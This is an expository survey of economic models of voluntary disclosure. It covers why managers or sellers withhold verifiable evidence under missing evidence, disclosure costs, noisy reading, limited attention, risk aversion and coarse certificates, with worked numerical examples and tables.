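Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, find s from the fact that buyers with correct beliefs don't overpay on average. In the running example, where values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, managers without evidence get s. The others get x or s, whichever is greater, which averages (1 + s²)/2. The average firm is worth 1/2, so

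qs + (1 − q)(1 + s²)/2 = 1/2.

This simplifies to s² = q(1 − s)², and taking square roots gives

s = √q/(1 + √q).

If a quarter of managers have no evidence, s is 1/3, so a third of the managers with evidence conceal it, and half of all managers are silent. For any share q of managers without evidence, the probability of silence in this example is √q.

| Managers without evidence | Share of managers with evidence who conceal it | Share of all managers who are silent |
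|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 4% | 17% | 20% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

As with the forgetful managers, disclosure becomes full as q goes to zero, but slowly, since q has to fall by three quarters to halve the amount of silence.

The reason is that the price of silent firms, s, must equal their average value. Firms whose managers have no evidence make up a share q of all firms and are worth 0.5 − s more than the price on average. Firms whose managers conceal evidence make up a share (1 − q)s and are worth s/2 less than the price on average. When s is small, these firms are few and only slightly overpriced, so even a small q is enough to offset their total shortfall, which is proportional to s².

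Smith gives the equation for any continuous distribution with average μ and lowest outcome a:

q(μ − s) = (1 − q) ∫ F(x) dx,

where F(x) is the probability that a firm is worth at most x and the integral runs from a to s. As s rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so there is exactly one solution, and it is always below μ. As q goes to zero, the integral must go to zero as well, which forces s down to a.

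In equilibrium, buyers pay less for a silent firm than they would under any other disclosure plan the managers could follow. With q at 25%, they would pay 0.5 if every manager with evidence disclosed it, or if none did, but in equilibrium they pay 1/3. Managers conceal evidence only when their firm is worth less than the average silent firm, so each concealment lowers that average. Smith credits the general result to a 2011 paper by Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer.

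### What changes when evidence may be missing

With a finite list of outcomes, the observer no longer learns the outcome from silence. Take the firm with five equally likely values from 0 to 4, and suppose that 1% of managers have no evidence. Only the manager of a worthless firm conceals evidence, but buyers now pay about 0.1 for a silent firm because a few silent managers have no evidence to show. The manager of a worthless firm, previously indifferent, now strictly prefers silence.

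When outcomes have no lower bound, the possibility that a manager has no evidence restores a finite price for a silent firm. If values are normally distributed and 1% of managers have no evidence, buyers pay 1.72 standard deviations below the average for a silent firm, and about 4% of managers with evidence conceal it. Smith shows that the percentage who conceal doesn't depend on the distribution's average or variance, as long as it is normal. Firms therefore wouldn't disclose more often just because buyers expect them to be profitable.

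Bad news from another source can lead silent managers to disclose. Suppose a quarter of managers have no evidence, so the price of a silent firm is 1/3, and buyers then unexpectedly learn that a particular silent firm is worth less than 0.5. If the firm stays silent, its price falls to 1/6. A manager who has been hiding a value of 0.3 now gains by proving it. Jung and Kwon point out that such disclosures show that the news isn't as bad as investors feared, but also reveal that the manager had been withholding information.

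The chance to hide bad outcomes affects which outcomes occur. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a player secretly chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a risky one equally likely to be worth 0 or 6. The player cares only about the observer's belief and may not receive evidence of the result.

If the observer expected the player to choose the safe project, they would believe the outcome was 4 when the player showed nothing. The player could then switch to the risky project, show a 6 and hide a 0, so the player can't be certain to choose the safe project in equilibrium. If the player receives evidence no more than half the time, the player chooses the risky project in the only equilibrium. The observer anticipates this, so the player gets 3 on average instead of 4.

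Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that such a player always gets at least half of what the best project would bring, if outcomes can't be negative and the player has some chance of having evidence. If the player is certain to have evidence, the equilibrium is again full disclosure, and the player chooses the project with the highest average outcome.

### Paying to disclose

Now suppose that every manager has evidence and buyers know it, but showing it costs c. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the profit lost when competitors learn something useful, which accountants call a *proprietary cost*. *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (Jovanovic, 1982) and a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia introduced the standard model.

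A manager who discloses gets x − c, so at the threshold t this must equal the price of a silent firm:

t − c = E[x | x below t].

When values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, firms below the disclosure threshold t are worth t/2 on average, so t is twice the disclosure cost c. If disclosure costs 0.1, managers of firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and buyers pay 0.1 for a silent firm. The manager of a firm worth 0.15 knows that this price is too low, but proving the firm's value would leave only 0.05 after the disclosure cost.

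The solution t = 2c applies while c is below 1/2. At higher costs nobody discloses. Buyers then pay 0.5 for every firm, and even the manager of a firm worth 1 wouldn't gain by paying to prove its value.

The cost is a pure loss to managers as a group, because disclosure doesn't change the average price. A share 1 − 2c of managers pay c, so the average loss is c(1 − 2c). This loss is greatest when c is 0.25, where it equals 0.125 per firm, a quarter of the average firm's value. Managers would be better off if they could all commit to silence in advance. But once they know their firms' values, those with good firms want to disclose, and they ignore that doing so lowers the price of silent firms.

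Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal and that governments should subsidize sales without disclosure. He urged caution because his model makes misrepresentation impossible. Smith added that the conclusion depends on the type of disclosure cost, since information that harms the firm by helping its competitors may benefit society.

Richardson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) summarizes two of Verrecchia's results: the threshold rises with the cost of disclosure and falls as the information becomes more precise. For example, suppose imprecise evidence can only move buyers' estimates to values between 0.25 and 0.75, all equally likely. With a cost of 0.1, the threshold is 0.45 and 40% of managers stay silent, compared with 20% when the evidence is exact. Imprecise evidence moves the price less, so fewer managers find disclosure worth the cost.

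The shape of the distribution also matters, and its effect differs between the two obstacles. The table shows what share of managers with evidence stay silent in the running example and in the two uneven distributions used earlier.

| Firm values | 1% of managers have no evidence | Disclosure costs 0.01 | Disclosure costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 9% | 2% | 20% |
| Mostly near 1 (probability x^9 of being worth less than x) | 3% | One in a billion | 100% |
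| Mostly near 0 (probability x^(1/9)) | 51% | 61% | 78% |

A disclosure cost of 0.1 prevents all disclosure when most firms are worth nearly 1, because the best firm is worth only 0.1 more than the average one. When most firms are nearly worthless, a 1% chance of missing evidence leads half the managers who have evidence to withhold it. But the firms of those who withhold it are all worth less than about 0.002, so buyers remain almost as well informed as under full disclosure.

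Both obstacles can be present at once. In the running example, a 25% chance of missing evidence alone raises the threshold to 0.33, a cost of 0.1 alone raises it to 0.2, and the two together raise it to 0.44.

Smith suggests that the cost of disclosure better explains why managers withhold information they clearly have, such as the results of each company division. Missing evidence better explains silence from drug companies, since investors don't know when clinical trial results will arrive.

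### One random cost

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu and colleagues treat both obstacles as a single cost c that varies between managers and that buyers can't observe. A manager discloses if x − c is at least s. A manager with no evidence has an infinite cost. Dye's model is the case where the cost is either zero or infinite, and Verrecchia's is the case where every manager has the same cost.

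Akerlof's used-car market fits the same framework. An owner values a car at two thirds of its worth to a buyer, so keeping the car is like disclosing its quality at a cost of one third of that worth. Full disclosure in this sense means that every owner keeps the car and the market collapses.

Bertomeu and colleagues use this framework to ask when full disclosure remains an equilibrium if disclosure is costly. With the worst possible outcome normalized to 0, full disclosure is an equilibrium if and only if the outcome x minus the disclosure cost c is at least 0 with probability one. Even the most skeptical buyers pay 0 for a silent firm, so a manager who would have less than 0 after paying to disclose stays silent.

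In the running example, a fixed cost of 0.1 fails this test because some firms are worth less than 0.1. A cost equal to 30% of the firm's value passes because a manager who discloses always keeps the other 70%. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium. If buyers paid 0.35 for a silent firm, managers of firms worth less than 0.5 would stay silent. Those firms are worth only 0.25 on average, so buyers would be overpaying, as they would at every other positive price.

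A cost of 60% of the firm's value also passes the test, but it allows two equilibria. In one, buyers pay nothing for a firm that doesn't disclose, so everyone discloses and keeps 40% of the value. In the other, nobody discloses and buyers pay 0.5 for every firm. No manager would gain by disclosing in that case, since even the best firm would bring only 0.4 after the cost.

Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full and partial disclosure can both be equilibria more generally, when costs vary randomly between zero and the firm's value and enough managers have costs close to that value. To choose between equilibria, they let managers propose how buyers should interpret silence. Buyers accept the proposal if it correctly describes exactly the managers who would gain from it. With the 60% cost, managers could propose that buyers pay 0.5 for silent firms. The proposal is credible because every manager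 would gain and the average firm is worth 0.5.

This test always selects the equilibrium with the highest price for silence. Full disclosure therefore passes only if no equilibrium has less disclosure.

The test also removes some odd equilibria that arise when disclosure has a fixed cost. In one example, disclosure costs 3 and firms come from two groups, with typical values of about 2.7 and 7.4. In the three equilibria, buyers pay about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8 for a silent firm. In the middle one, a higher cost leads to more disclosure. The test selects the equilibrium with a price of 5.8, in which a higher cost leads to less disclosure, as one would expect.

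Bertomeu and colleagues also show that full disclosure can be restored, however much evidence costs, if managers can publicly spend less than that amount. Suppose proof costs 0.1 and a firm is worth 0.05. Its manager could spend 0.05 on an audit that proves nothing, and buyers could infer the firm's value from the amount spent. Nobody gains by imitating this manager, because the price only covers the spending. But this is costly signaling rather than disclosure, and everyone who uses it ends up with nothing. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally coordinate on such an outcome.

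### Heavy tails

A fixed cost c doesn't always lead to silence when outcomes have no lower bound. The manager at the threshold must gain exactly c from being distinguished from firms below the threshold. In the running example this gain is t/2, which approaches zero as the threshold approaches the worst outcome, so for any cost below 1/2 there is a threshold at which the gain equals the cost.

Under the Laplace distribution, which makes extreme outcomes more likely than the normal distribution does, the gain never gets that small. With density e^(−|x|)/2, firms below any negative threshold are worth, on average, exactly 1 less than the threshold. If disclosure costs less than 1, the manager at the threshold always gains by disclosing, so no equilibrium has partial disclosure. Bertomeu and colleagues use this example to correct the common statement that disclosure costs imply strategic silence.

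The only remaining candidate is full disclosure, which would require buyers to value a silent firm at minus infinity. Suppose instead that the distribution's lowest value is −10 and disclosure costs 0.5. Managers of firms within about 1.26 of that value then stay silent, but only about six firms in 100,000 are in that range. In practice, then, silence can be extremely rare even when disclosure has a substantial cost.

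With normally distributed values, the gain from disclosing falls to zero in the lower tail, but slowly. If disclosure costs 0.28 standard deviations, only about the worst 1 in 740 firms stay silent.

### An estimate from earnings forecasts

In both standard models, managers never disclose outcomes below a certain threshold. In practice, managers often forecast bad earnings. Random disclosure costs can explain this, because a manager with bad news may have a low cost, or even a negative one if silence risks a lawsuit.

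Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model from 19,060 annual observations of firms whose managers could issue a forecast of next year's earnings. They measured earnings as the difference from analysts' consensus, divided by the standard deviation of actual earnings. Researchers can't see what silent managers knew, so they used a *probit*, a standard statistical model of yes-or-no choices, to estimate how managers' decisions to forecast were related to the earnings that firms later reported.

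In the fitted model, better news makes a manager only slightly more likely to issue a forecast. The probability is 34% if the firm's earnings later match the consensus exactly, 38% if they turn out one standard deviation above it, and 30% if they turn out one standard deviation below.

The implied cost of disclosure averages 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. Since the model assumes normally distributed costs, these figures imply that about a third of managers have negative costs and would disclose even if it slightly lowered the price. The market values a silent firm at only 0.11 below the consensus.

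The standard deviation of managers' expectations of earnings is 0.65, and that of the cost is about six times as large. The news therefore accounts for only about 2.5% of the variance in the net benefit of disclosing. The estimated "cost" includes every other reason a manager might have to speak or stay silent, so we can't tell from it which obstacle keeps managers silent.

It also assumes that costs are unrelated to the news. Bertomeu and colleagues show that without this assumption the data no longer determine the cost. The data rule out only correlations below about −0.15, and for some strong positive correlations, two different pairs of average cost and spread fit equally well.

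### When the buyer can take in only part of the evidence

Evidence can also stay hidden because the buyer has limited time. In a variant of Milgrom's sales game, the salesman has N observations about the product, but the buyer can take in only k of them. The observations are independent given the product's quality, and higher ones always indicate higher quality. There is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favorable observations (Milgrom's Proposition 7).

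The buyer accounts for this selection. He takes each reported observation at its lowest possible value and concludes that every unreported one is no better than the worst of those reported. If the salesman reports fewer than k, the buyer assumes that all the others are as bad as they could be.

As a simplified example, suppose a firm's value is the average of three independent ratings, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the manager can show only one. The manager shows the best, and the other two stay hidden. If the best is 0.9, buyers infer that the other two are spread evenly below 0.9 and expect them to average 0.45, so they pay 0.6. If the manager showed a rating of 0.5 instead, buyers would pay only 0.33.

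A firm with ratings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 is worth 0.8, and one with ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 is worth 0.4, but both sell for 0.6 because managers can show only one rating. If they could show two, the prices would be 0.7 and 0.4. The better firm's manager would like to prove more but can't.

Full disclosure fails here because the manager can't prove the exact outcome, even though buyers are fully skeptical, disclosure is free and everyone knows the manager has all three ratings.

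### When the buyer may misread the evidence

In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study investors who see a disclosed value only with random error. A firm pays c to disclose and does not know in advance how investors will read its report. The investors' error can make firms disclose more.

In the extreme case of the running example, buyers can't read the report at all and see only whether the manager paid for one. If managers of firms worth more than t pay, buyers value those firms at (1 + t)/2 and the others at t/2, a difference of 0.5 whatever t is. Every manager therefore pays when a report costs 0.3, whereas 60% would stay silent if buyers could read the reports perfectly.

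A manager with a poor firm benefits from the error because buyers may mistake the firm for a better one. The manager shows the evidence with probability one, but buyers learn nothing from it. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu call such cases full disclosure, although the observer doesn't learn the outcome.

Their main result assumes that values and errors are normally distributed. If the cost is below some positive threshold, the only equilibrium is for every firm to disclose. This holds even when the cost and the standard deviation of the error both equal one standard deviation of firm value. Above the threshold, there are exactly two equilibria, one with frequent disclosure and one with rare disclosure.

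In the equilibrium with frequent disclosure, a higher cost leads to more disclosure. When reports are almost unreadable, the critical cost is about 1.6 standard deviations of firm value. At a cost of 2 standard deviations, about 91% of firms disclose in one equilibrium and 9% in the other. At 2.5, the figures are 98% and 2%. Firms pay the higher cost only if investors value disclosing firms much more than silent ones, which happens when only the very worst firms stay silent or only the very best disclose.

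Even a tiny error creates an equilibrium with nearly full disclosure, however high the disclosure cost, although a model with no error has only the usual partial disclosure. This result requires values to have no lower bound, because the price following silence must be able to fall far enough to make disclosure worth its cost. When there is a worst outcome, full disclosure is impossible if the cost exceeds the difference between the average and the worst outcome.

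The equilibrium with frequent disclosure also looks fragile. In the example with a cost of 2, if slightly fewer than 91% of firms disclosed, the benefit of disclosing would fall below the cost, so still more firms would stop. Firms prefer the equilibrium with rare disclosure, and Bertomeu and colleagues acknowledge that firms could reach it if they could credibly propose how investors should interpret silence. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, they test equilibria by asking whether firms could make such a proposal. In the paper on noise, they leave open which equilibrium prevails, noting that the many firms and investors in a large market have no obvious way to coordinate.

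They also suggest that the model explains why companies buy environmental and social ratings that critics call expensive and unreliable. A company without a rating looks bad, and an unreliable rating helps weaker companies pass for stronger ones.

If disclosure is free but evidence may be missing, there is only one equilibrium even when investors misread reports. More error then leads to more disclosure, because managers with somewhat worse news disclose it in the hope that investors will read it favorably.

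## When a better impression does not always pay

Suppose the manager in the running example wants a bank loan instead of a high price. Firm values are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the bank lends a fixed sum to any firm it expects to be worth at least 0.5. If every manager stays silent, the bank expects each firm to be worth 0.5, so it lends to all of them. Nobody gains by disclosing, because even a manager who proves a value of 0.9 gets the same loan.

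It is therefore an equilibrium for every manager to stay silent, even though values are continuous, disclosure is free and every manager can disclose alone. The averaging proof fails at step 2 because a rise in the bank's belief does not always benefit the manager.

### An observer who accepts or rejects

Full disclosure is an equilibrium of the loan game too. If the bank assumes that silent firms are worthless, managers of firms worth at least 0.5 prove it, and half of all firms get loans.

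Under the show-or-hide rule, all managers can stay silent in equilibrium only if the bank's standard is low enough. Suppose the bank requires an expected value of 0.6. If it lent to silent firms, every manager whose firm is worth less than 0.6 would stay silent. Even if all the others stayed silent too, the average value of silent firms would be only 0.5. So the bank refuses to lend to silent firms, and managers of firms worth more than 0.6 disclose.

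Grossman's richer rule lets managers avoid this. Every manager whose firm is worth at least 0.2 can say that it is worth at least 0.2 and nothing more. These firms are worth 0.6 on average, so the bank lends to them, and managers of worse firms can't truthfully say the same. If the bank responds to any other statement by assuming the lowest value consistent with it, no manager gains by saying something else. The bank then lends to 80% of firms, compared with 40% if it knew every firm's value.

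Managers couldn't raise this figure even if they could bind themselves to a disclosure plan before learning their firms' values, an ability economists call *commitment*. *Information design* is the study of the best plan under commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) proves that when outcomes are continuous and the observer has only two possible responses, some equilibrium gives the player as much as commitment would.

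Commitment can be very valuable when there are few outcomes. In an example by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a defendant is guilty with probability 30%, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor knows the truth and wants a conviction. A prosecutor who could commit to a rule in advance would recommend convicting every guilty defendant and a random three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of those recommended for conviction would be guilty, so the judge would convict all of them, 60% of all defendants.

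Without commitment, a prosecutor with an innocent defendant would always choose the statement that leads to conviction. The judge would anticipate this and convict only the 30% of defendants whom the prosecutor proved guilty.

The prosecutor's plan fails because it treats identical defendants differently at random. With continuous outcomes, the player can instead separate outcomes by value, as the managers did at 0.2. A long finite list of outcomes works almost as well. Titova and Zhang show that the player loses at most the probability of a single outcome, which is one percentage point if there are a hundred equally likely outcomes. Continuity helps the player hide information here, although it removes the last possibility of silence in the standard game.

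Titova and Zhang also give two tests for equilibrium in any game where the player always prefers a higher response and the observer has finitely many responses. First, at each outcome, the player must get at least as much as they would by proving that outcome exactly. Second, the observer must be willing to make each response, given the outcomes that lead to it. Every equilibrium passes both tests, and any plan that passes both is an equilibrium if it never randomizes the response to an outcome.

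When the observer can only accept or reject, the first test does not hurt the player. The only player who could object is one whose outcome deserves acceptance but whom the observer rejects. Accepting that outcome too benefits the player and makes the observer more willing to accept the whole group.

### Three or more responses

With three possible responses, the player may have to choose between getting the best response more often and getting the middle one more often. In an example from *Withholding Verifiable Information*, a product's quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The buyer buys nothing if she expects a quality below 0.5, the product alone if she expects between 0.5 and 0.75, and a bundle with an add-on if she expects more than 0.75. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and p from the product alone.

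| Profit from the product alone (p) | Average profit under full disclosure | In the seller's best equilibrium | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.609 | 0.6125 |

When p is 0, only the bundle matters. Sellers with quality above 0.5 all claim "at least 0.5", so the buyer infers an average quality of 0.75 and takes the bundle.

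When p is 0.5, the best plan divides sellers into two groups. Those with qualities between 5/16 and 11/16 sell the product alone. Those above 11/16, together with those between 1/4 and 5/16, sell the bundle. The groups' average qualities are exactly 0.5 and 0.75, the lowest at which the buyer will accept each offer. If either average were higher, the seller could add more poor products to the group.

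*Withholding Verifiable Information* shows that this pattern is general. Every equilibrium payoff can be achieved by grouping outcomes so that any gap in a group contains only outcomes that get a less favorable response. Every average profit between the full disclosure level and the seller's best is also an equilibrium profit.

When p is 0.6, the seller would like to sell the product alone for qualities up to 0.83. But sellers with qualities between 0.75 and 0.83 would do better by proving their quality and selling the bundle, so the middle group stops at 0.75 in the best equilibrium. This costs the seller only about half a percent of the profit available with commitment.

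When sellers can prove quality, a more eager buyer can also lower their average profit. Suppose p is 0.95 and the buyer becomes willing to take the bundle at an expected quality of 0.70 instead of 0.75. Sellers with qualities between 0.70 and 0.75 can now sell the bundle by proving their quality, so they no longer raise the average of the middle group. The share of sellers who sell nothing rises from 19% to 20%, and average profit falls from 0.784 to 0.780. *Withholding Verifiable Information* makes the same point about an expert who wants a voter to support a bill and may be worse off when the voter becomes more favorable to it.

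The smaller the steps in the observer's response, the less the player can gain by hiding. Suppose buyers in the running example pay a firm's expected value rounded down to the nearest 0.01. If managers prove everything, they get 0.495 on average. They can't get more than 0.5 on average in any equilibrium, because buyers with correct beliefs don't overpay. Hiding therefore raises the average price by at most 0.005. Managers who face the bank can gain much more, because the bank has only two responses.

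### An observer who sets the terms

In the running example, competing buyers pay a firm's full expected value, so a manager with good evidence keeps the benefit of showing it. Grossman's seller also benefits, because the seller sets the price. But an observer who sets the price can take the whole benefit.

*Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing* (Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, 2019) studies a buyer who can prove how much she values a product before a monopolist sets its price. Her value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the product costs nothing to make. She would like to seem less keen than she is.

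If the buyer stays silent whatever her value, the monopolist sets the price P at 0.5, which maximizes P(1 − P). Her average surplus, meaning her value minus the price when she buys, is then 1/8. If she proves her value, the monopolist charges exactly that amount and her surplus is zero. Her surplus from silence is never negative, so silence at every value is an equilibrium.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium. If the monopolist assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 1 and charges her 1, the buyer gets no surplus whether or not she discloses, so she may as well prove her value. Her average surplus is then 0, and the monopolist's average profit rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

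There are many equilibria in between, but under the show-or-hide rule no buyer does better in any of them than under universal silence. Let P be the price after silence. Every buyer with a value above P stays silent, because proving her value would leave her no surplus. If P were below 0.5, the monopolist could raise it to 0.5 and earn 1/4, which is more than P(1 − P). So P is at least 0.5, the price under universal silence.

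Buyers can do better if they can prove a range. Suppose those with values above 1/2 prove only that their value is between 1/2 and 1, those between 1/4 and 1/2 prove that range, and so on, halving each time. When values are spread evenly between a and b, the monopolist charges a whenever a is at least b/2, because a higher price would lose too many sales. So every buyer buys at the bottom of her range. No buyer can truthfully claim a lower range, and if she makes any other statement, the monopolist assumes the highest value consistent with it.

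The average surplus is now 1/6 and the average profit 1/3, so both sides do better than when every buyer stays silent. Unraveling doesn't start, because the buyer at the bottom of each range has nothing to gain by leaving it. A buyer with a value of 0.5 pays 0.5 whether she proves that exact value or only that it lies between 0.5 and 1.

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman show that 1/6 is the highest average surplus possible when buyers can prove only intervals. Buyers can get more by combining separate intervals. For example, suppose buyers with values between 0.3 and 0.5 or between 0.9 and 1 prove only that they belong to this group. The monopolist earns the same from selling to the whole group at 0.3 as from selling only to those above 0.9 at 0.9, so 0.3 is an optimal price. If buyers between 0.5 and 0.9 prove that their values lie in that range, and those below 0.3 do the same with a series of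 ranges, each half as long as the one above it, the average surplus is 0.18.

| What buyers prove | Average surplus | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Ranges that halve each time | 0.167 | 0.33 |
| Ranges with one group of separate intervals | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| The best information structure for buyers | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows the limit if someone other than the buyer could design what the monopolist learns. An *information structure* is any rule that turns the player's outcome into a signal for the observer, possibly at random. Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris worked out which pairs of surplus and profit such rules can produce. A pair is possible exactly when the buyer gets at least 0, the monopolist gets at least the 1/4 it can earn without any information, and together they get at most 1/2.

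### Almost any result can be an equilibrium

In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali and colleagues prove that disclosure alone can produce nearly all of these pairs. Their theorem applies to many games besides pricing, under three assumptions.

1. The player never strictly gains by fully revealing the outcome, compared with leaving the observer with any belief that allows for it.
2. Every statement has a worst-case type.
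3. Outcomes have a density, and the observer's best payoff changes continuously with the observer's belief. When several responses are equally good for the observer, a slight change in belief is enough to favor the one that is best or worst for the player, or a response very close to it.

Under these assumptions, the disclosure game has equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair that some information structure could give the player and the observer.

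The first part of the proof covers information structures that sort outcomes into a finite number of non-overlapping groups. The player states which group the outcome belongs to, and nobody outside a group can truthfully claim to be in it. If the player says anything else, the observer assumes the worst-case type. By the second assumption, the player then gets no more than from full disclosure, and by the first, full disclosure is no better than stating only the group.

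The second part covers information structures that randomly assign an outcome to different groups. A player who knows the outcome won't randomize between two statements unless they are equally good. But if outcomes have a density, we can cut their range into tiny pieces and divide neighboring pieces among the groups in the required proportions. Each group's average then hardly changes, and each outcome belongs to only one group.

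With only two possible values, voluntary disclosure can leave buyers without surplus that another information structure would give them. Suppose a buyer values a product at 1 or 3 with equal probability. The monopolist would charge a silent buyer 3, because selling to half the buyers at 3 earns more than selling to all of them at 1. An information structure could group half of the high-value buyers with all the low-value ones. High-value buyers would then make up a third of the group, so the monopolist would be willing to charge it 1, and the average surplus over all buyers would be 0.5. In the disclosure game, every high-value buyer would want to join that group, which would push the price back to 3. High-value buyers therefore get zero surplus in every equilibrium.

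The theorem can also fail if we drop one of the other assumptions. Without worst-case types, players with low outcomes may want to pass for those with high ones and vice versa, in which case even full disclosure isn't close to any equilibrium. Without the continuity assumption, the observer might choose the player's favorite response only when all outcomes seem exactly equally likely. An information structure could create that belief, but every player would want to take advantage of it, and the outcomes would then no longer be equally likely.

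The first assumption can hold even when the observer doesn't have all the bargaining power. If the buyer sometimes names the price and the monopolist names it otherwise, her disclosure matters only when the monopolist names it, and in that case proof still gains her nothing. The assumption also holds when a proposer offers a policy to someone with a veto, and when an insurer offers contracts to a customer who knows her own risk. In each case, an observer who knows everything makes an offer that leaves the player no better off than if she refused it.

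This complicates the debate over whether insurance customers should be allowed to show genetic test results. Disclosure could bring them close to the best result possible under any information structure. It could also lead to an equilibrium where they have to reveal everything, and they might then be better off under a ban. We can't tell from the theorem which equilibrium to expect.

A tiny reward for telling the whole truth, an idea from Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, can narrow the possibilities. If all buyers stay silent, those with values below 0.5 don't buy, so they would prove their values to collect the reward. The monopolist could then sell to them too. Ali and colleagues show that in the pricing game the reward rules out every equilibrium with lost sales. But nearly every way of dividing the full gains from trade remains possible, with the buyer getting anywhere from almost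 nothing to almost 1/4.

In *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018) let the informed party choose a disclosure plan before learning the value. The best plan always reveals some but not all of the information, and every worthwhile trade takes place. If the party chooses after learning the value, the same is true in every equilibrium that passes two standard refinements. They suggest that this helps explain why rating agencies publish coarse grades when issuers pay for them but continuous scores when investors pay.

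Competition between observers can make disclosure worthwhile again. In another example from Ali, Lewis and Vasserman, two shops stand 2 units apart at opposite ends of a street, and a customer is equally likely to live anywhere between them. Travel costs her 1 per unit of distance. Without disclosure, each shop charges 2. A customer who lives near one shop can prove her location to the farther shop, which cuts its price to 0 to win her over. She tells the nearer shop nothing. It infers that she lives close by but can charge only 1 because of the competing offer. Customers in the middle prove their location to both shops and pay less than 1. Even under the show-or-hide rule, every customer therefore pays less than she would without disclosure, and the shops earn less.

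### Players who don't know what the observer likes

A player may also be unsure which outcomes the observer prefers. In their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bond and Zeng describe a politician who could publish old tax returns. Some voters might take a high income as a sign of success, while others might prefer a low one because it would explain the low taxes the politician is known to have paid.

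This kind of uncertainty alone doesn't stop unraveling. Suppose the outcome x lies between −1 and 1, and the observer values it at x with probability 60% and at −x with probability 40%. Disclosing x then gives the player 0.2x on average, and silence gives 0.2s. A player who cares only about the average still discloses every x above s, so the usual argument applies.

Bond and Zeng add risk aversion. Suppose the two kinds of observer are equally likely and x is spread evenly around 0. Disclosing x then yields a payoff of either x or −x, which is a large gamble if x is extreme. If the outcomes kept silent are the extreme ones on both sides, they average 0, so silence removes the gamble by yielding 0 with either kind of observer.

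Silence has a drawback if observers are also risk-averse, because a silent player's outcome might be very high or very low. Suppose players value a gamble at its average minus its variance, while observers subtract only half the variance. Disclosing x is then worth −x² to the player. If players with outcomes further than t from 0 stay silent, silence is worth −(1 + t + t²)/6. The two are equal at t = 0.56, so about 44% of players stay silent. Players with outcomes closer to 0 disclose, because their gamble is small and silence would be worse for them.

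If observers disliked risk as much as players do, nobody would stay silent. This agrees with Bond and Zeng's general result that disclosure falls as players become more risk-averse and rises as observers do. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium in the example, because if an observer were certain that a silent player had an outcome of 1, silence would be the largest gamble.

### When disclosing looks bad

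Players sometimes hold back good news because they fear showing it would make them look insecure. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows how this can happen when observers have information of their own, such as a friend's opinion of a restaurant.

In their example, quality q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a player with quality of at least 0.4 holds a certificate that proves only that. The observer also hears a private opinion, which is good with probability q and otherwise bad. If nobody discloses, the observer expects a quality of 2/3 after a good opinion and 1/3 after a bad one. A silent player can therefore expect to receive

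q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = 1/3 + q/3.

Now suppose someone unexpectedly shows the certificate, and the observer concludes that this player only just qualified. The player then gets 0.4. Even a player who really did only just qualify would have got about 0.47 by staying silent, and better players lose more by disclosing, so nobody shows the certificate.

Players with lower quality are less likely to benefit from a good opinion, so they have the most to gain from showing a certificate. Standard refinements therefore support the observer's suspicion of players who show one. Disclosure by everyone who qualifies is also an equilibrium. If the private opinion distinguishes better among good players, there can be a third kind of equilibrium, in which players of middling quality show the certificate and the best do not. For example, when a player of quality q has a q³ chance of a good opinion, there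 is an equilibrium in which players with quality between 0.4 and 0.87 disclose.

As evidence, Harbaugh and To collected voicemail greetings and course syllabi from doctorate-holding economists in 26 departments in one US state. At universities with doctoral programs, 5% used a title such as "Dr" or "Professor" in their greeting, compared with 27% elsewhere. On syllabi, the figures were 1% and 41%. These differences fit the theory, but they may also reflect local custom, or students at doctoral universities may already assume that every lecturer has a doctorate.

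A certificate that required a quality above 0.5 would remove the problem. Even the most suspicious observer would think better of a player who showed it than of the weakest qualified player who didn't, and everyone who qualified would disclose. More grades also help. With one certificate for 0.4 to 0.6 and another for 0.6 and above, the best players always disclose. Silent players are then known to be below 0.6, so a certificate for at least 0.4 becomes good news too.

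Harbaugh and To prove that players disclose in every equilibrium if the grades are fine enough, and exact proof is the limiting case. In the example with exact proof, a player with quality q above 0.5 could prove more than the 1/3 + q/3 expected from silence, so universal silence would not be an equilibrium. More generally, the observer's estimates of silent players are correct on average, so some silent players expect to receive less than they could prove unless the observer's private information reveals each player's quality exactly. This information can therefore lead players to withhold good news only when the evidence is coarse.

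### A strict gain in every pool

Every equilibrium with hidden outcomes in this section contains a *pool* (a group of players whom the observer can't tell apart) in which nobody would strictly gain by proving their exact outcome. The uniqueness condition from Ali and colleagues rules out such pools by requiring that some type in every pool strictly prefers to separate from the rest. Under this condition, with continuous outcomes and the show-or-hide rule, the player shows the evidence with probability one.

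The condition holds in the standard game, where the observer pays the pool's average. It fails for the bank's borrowers, who can't get more than a loan, and for the monopolist's customers, who lose any surplus they reveal. It also fails in Harbaugh and To's example, where the best players have no way to prove how good they are.

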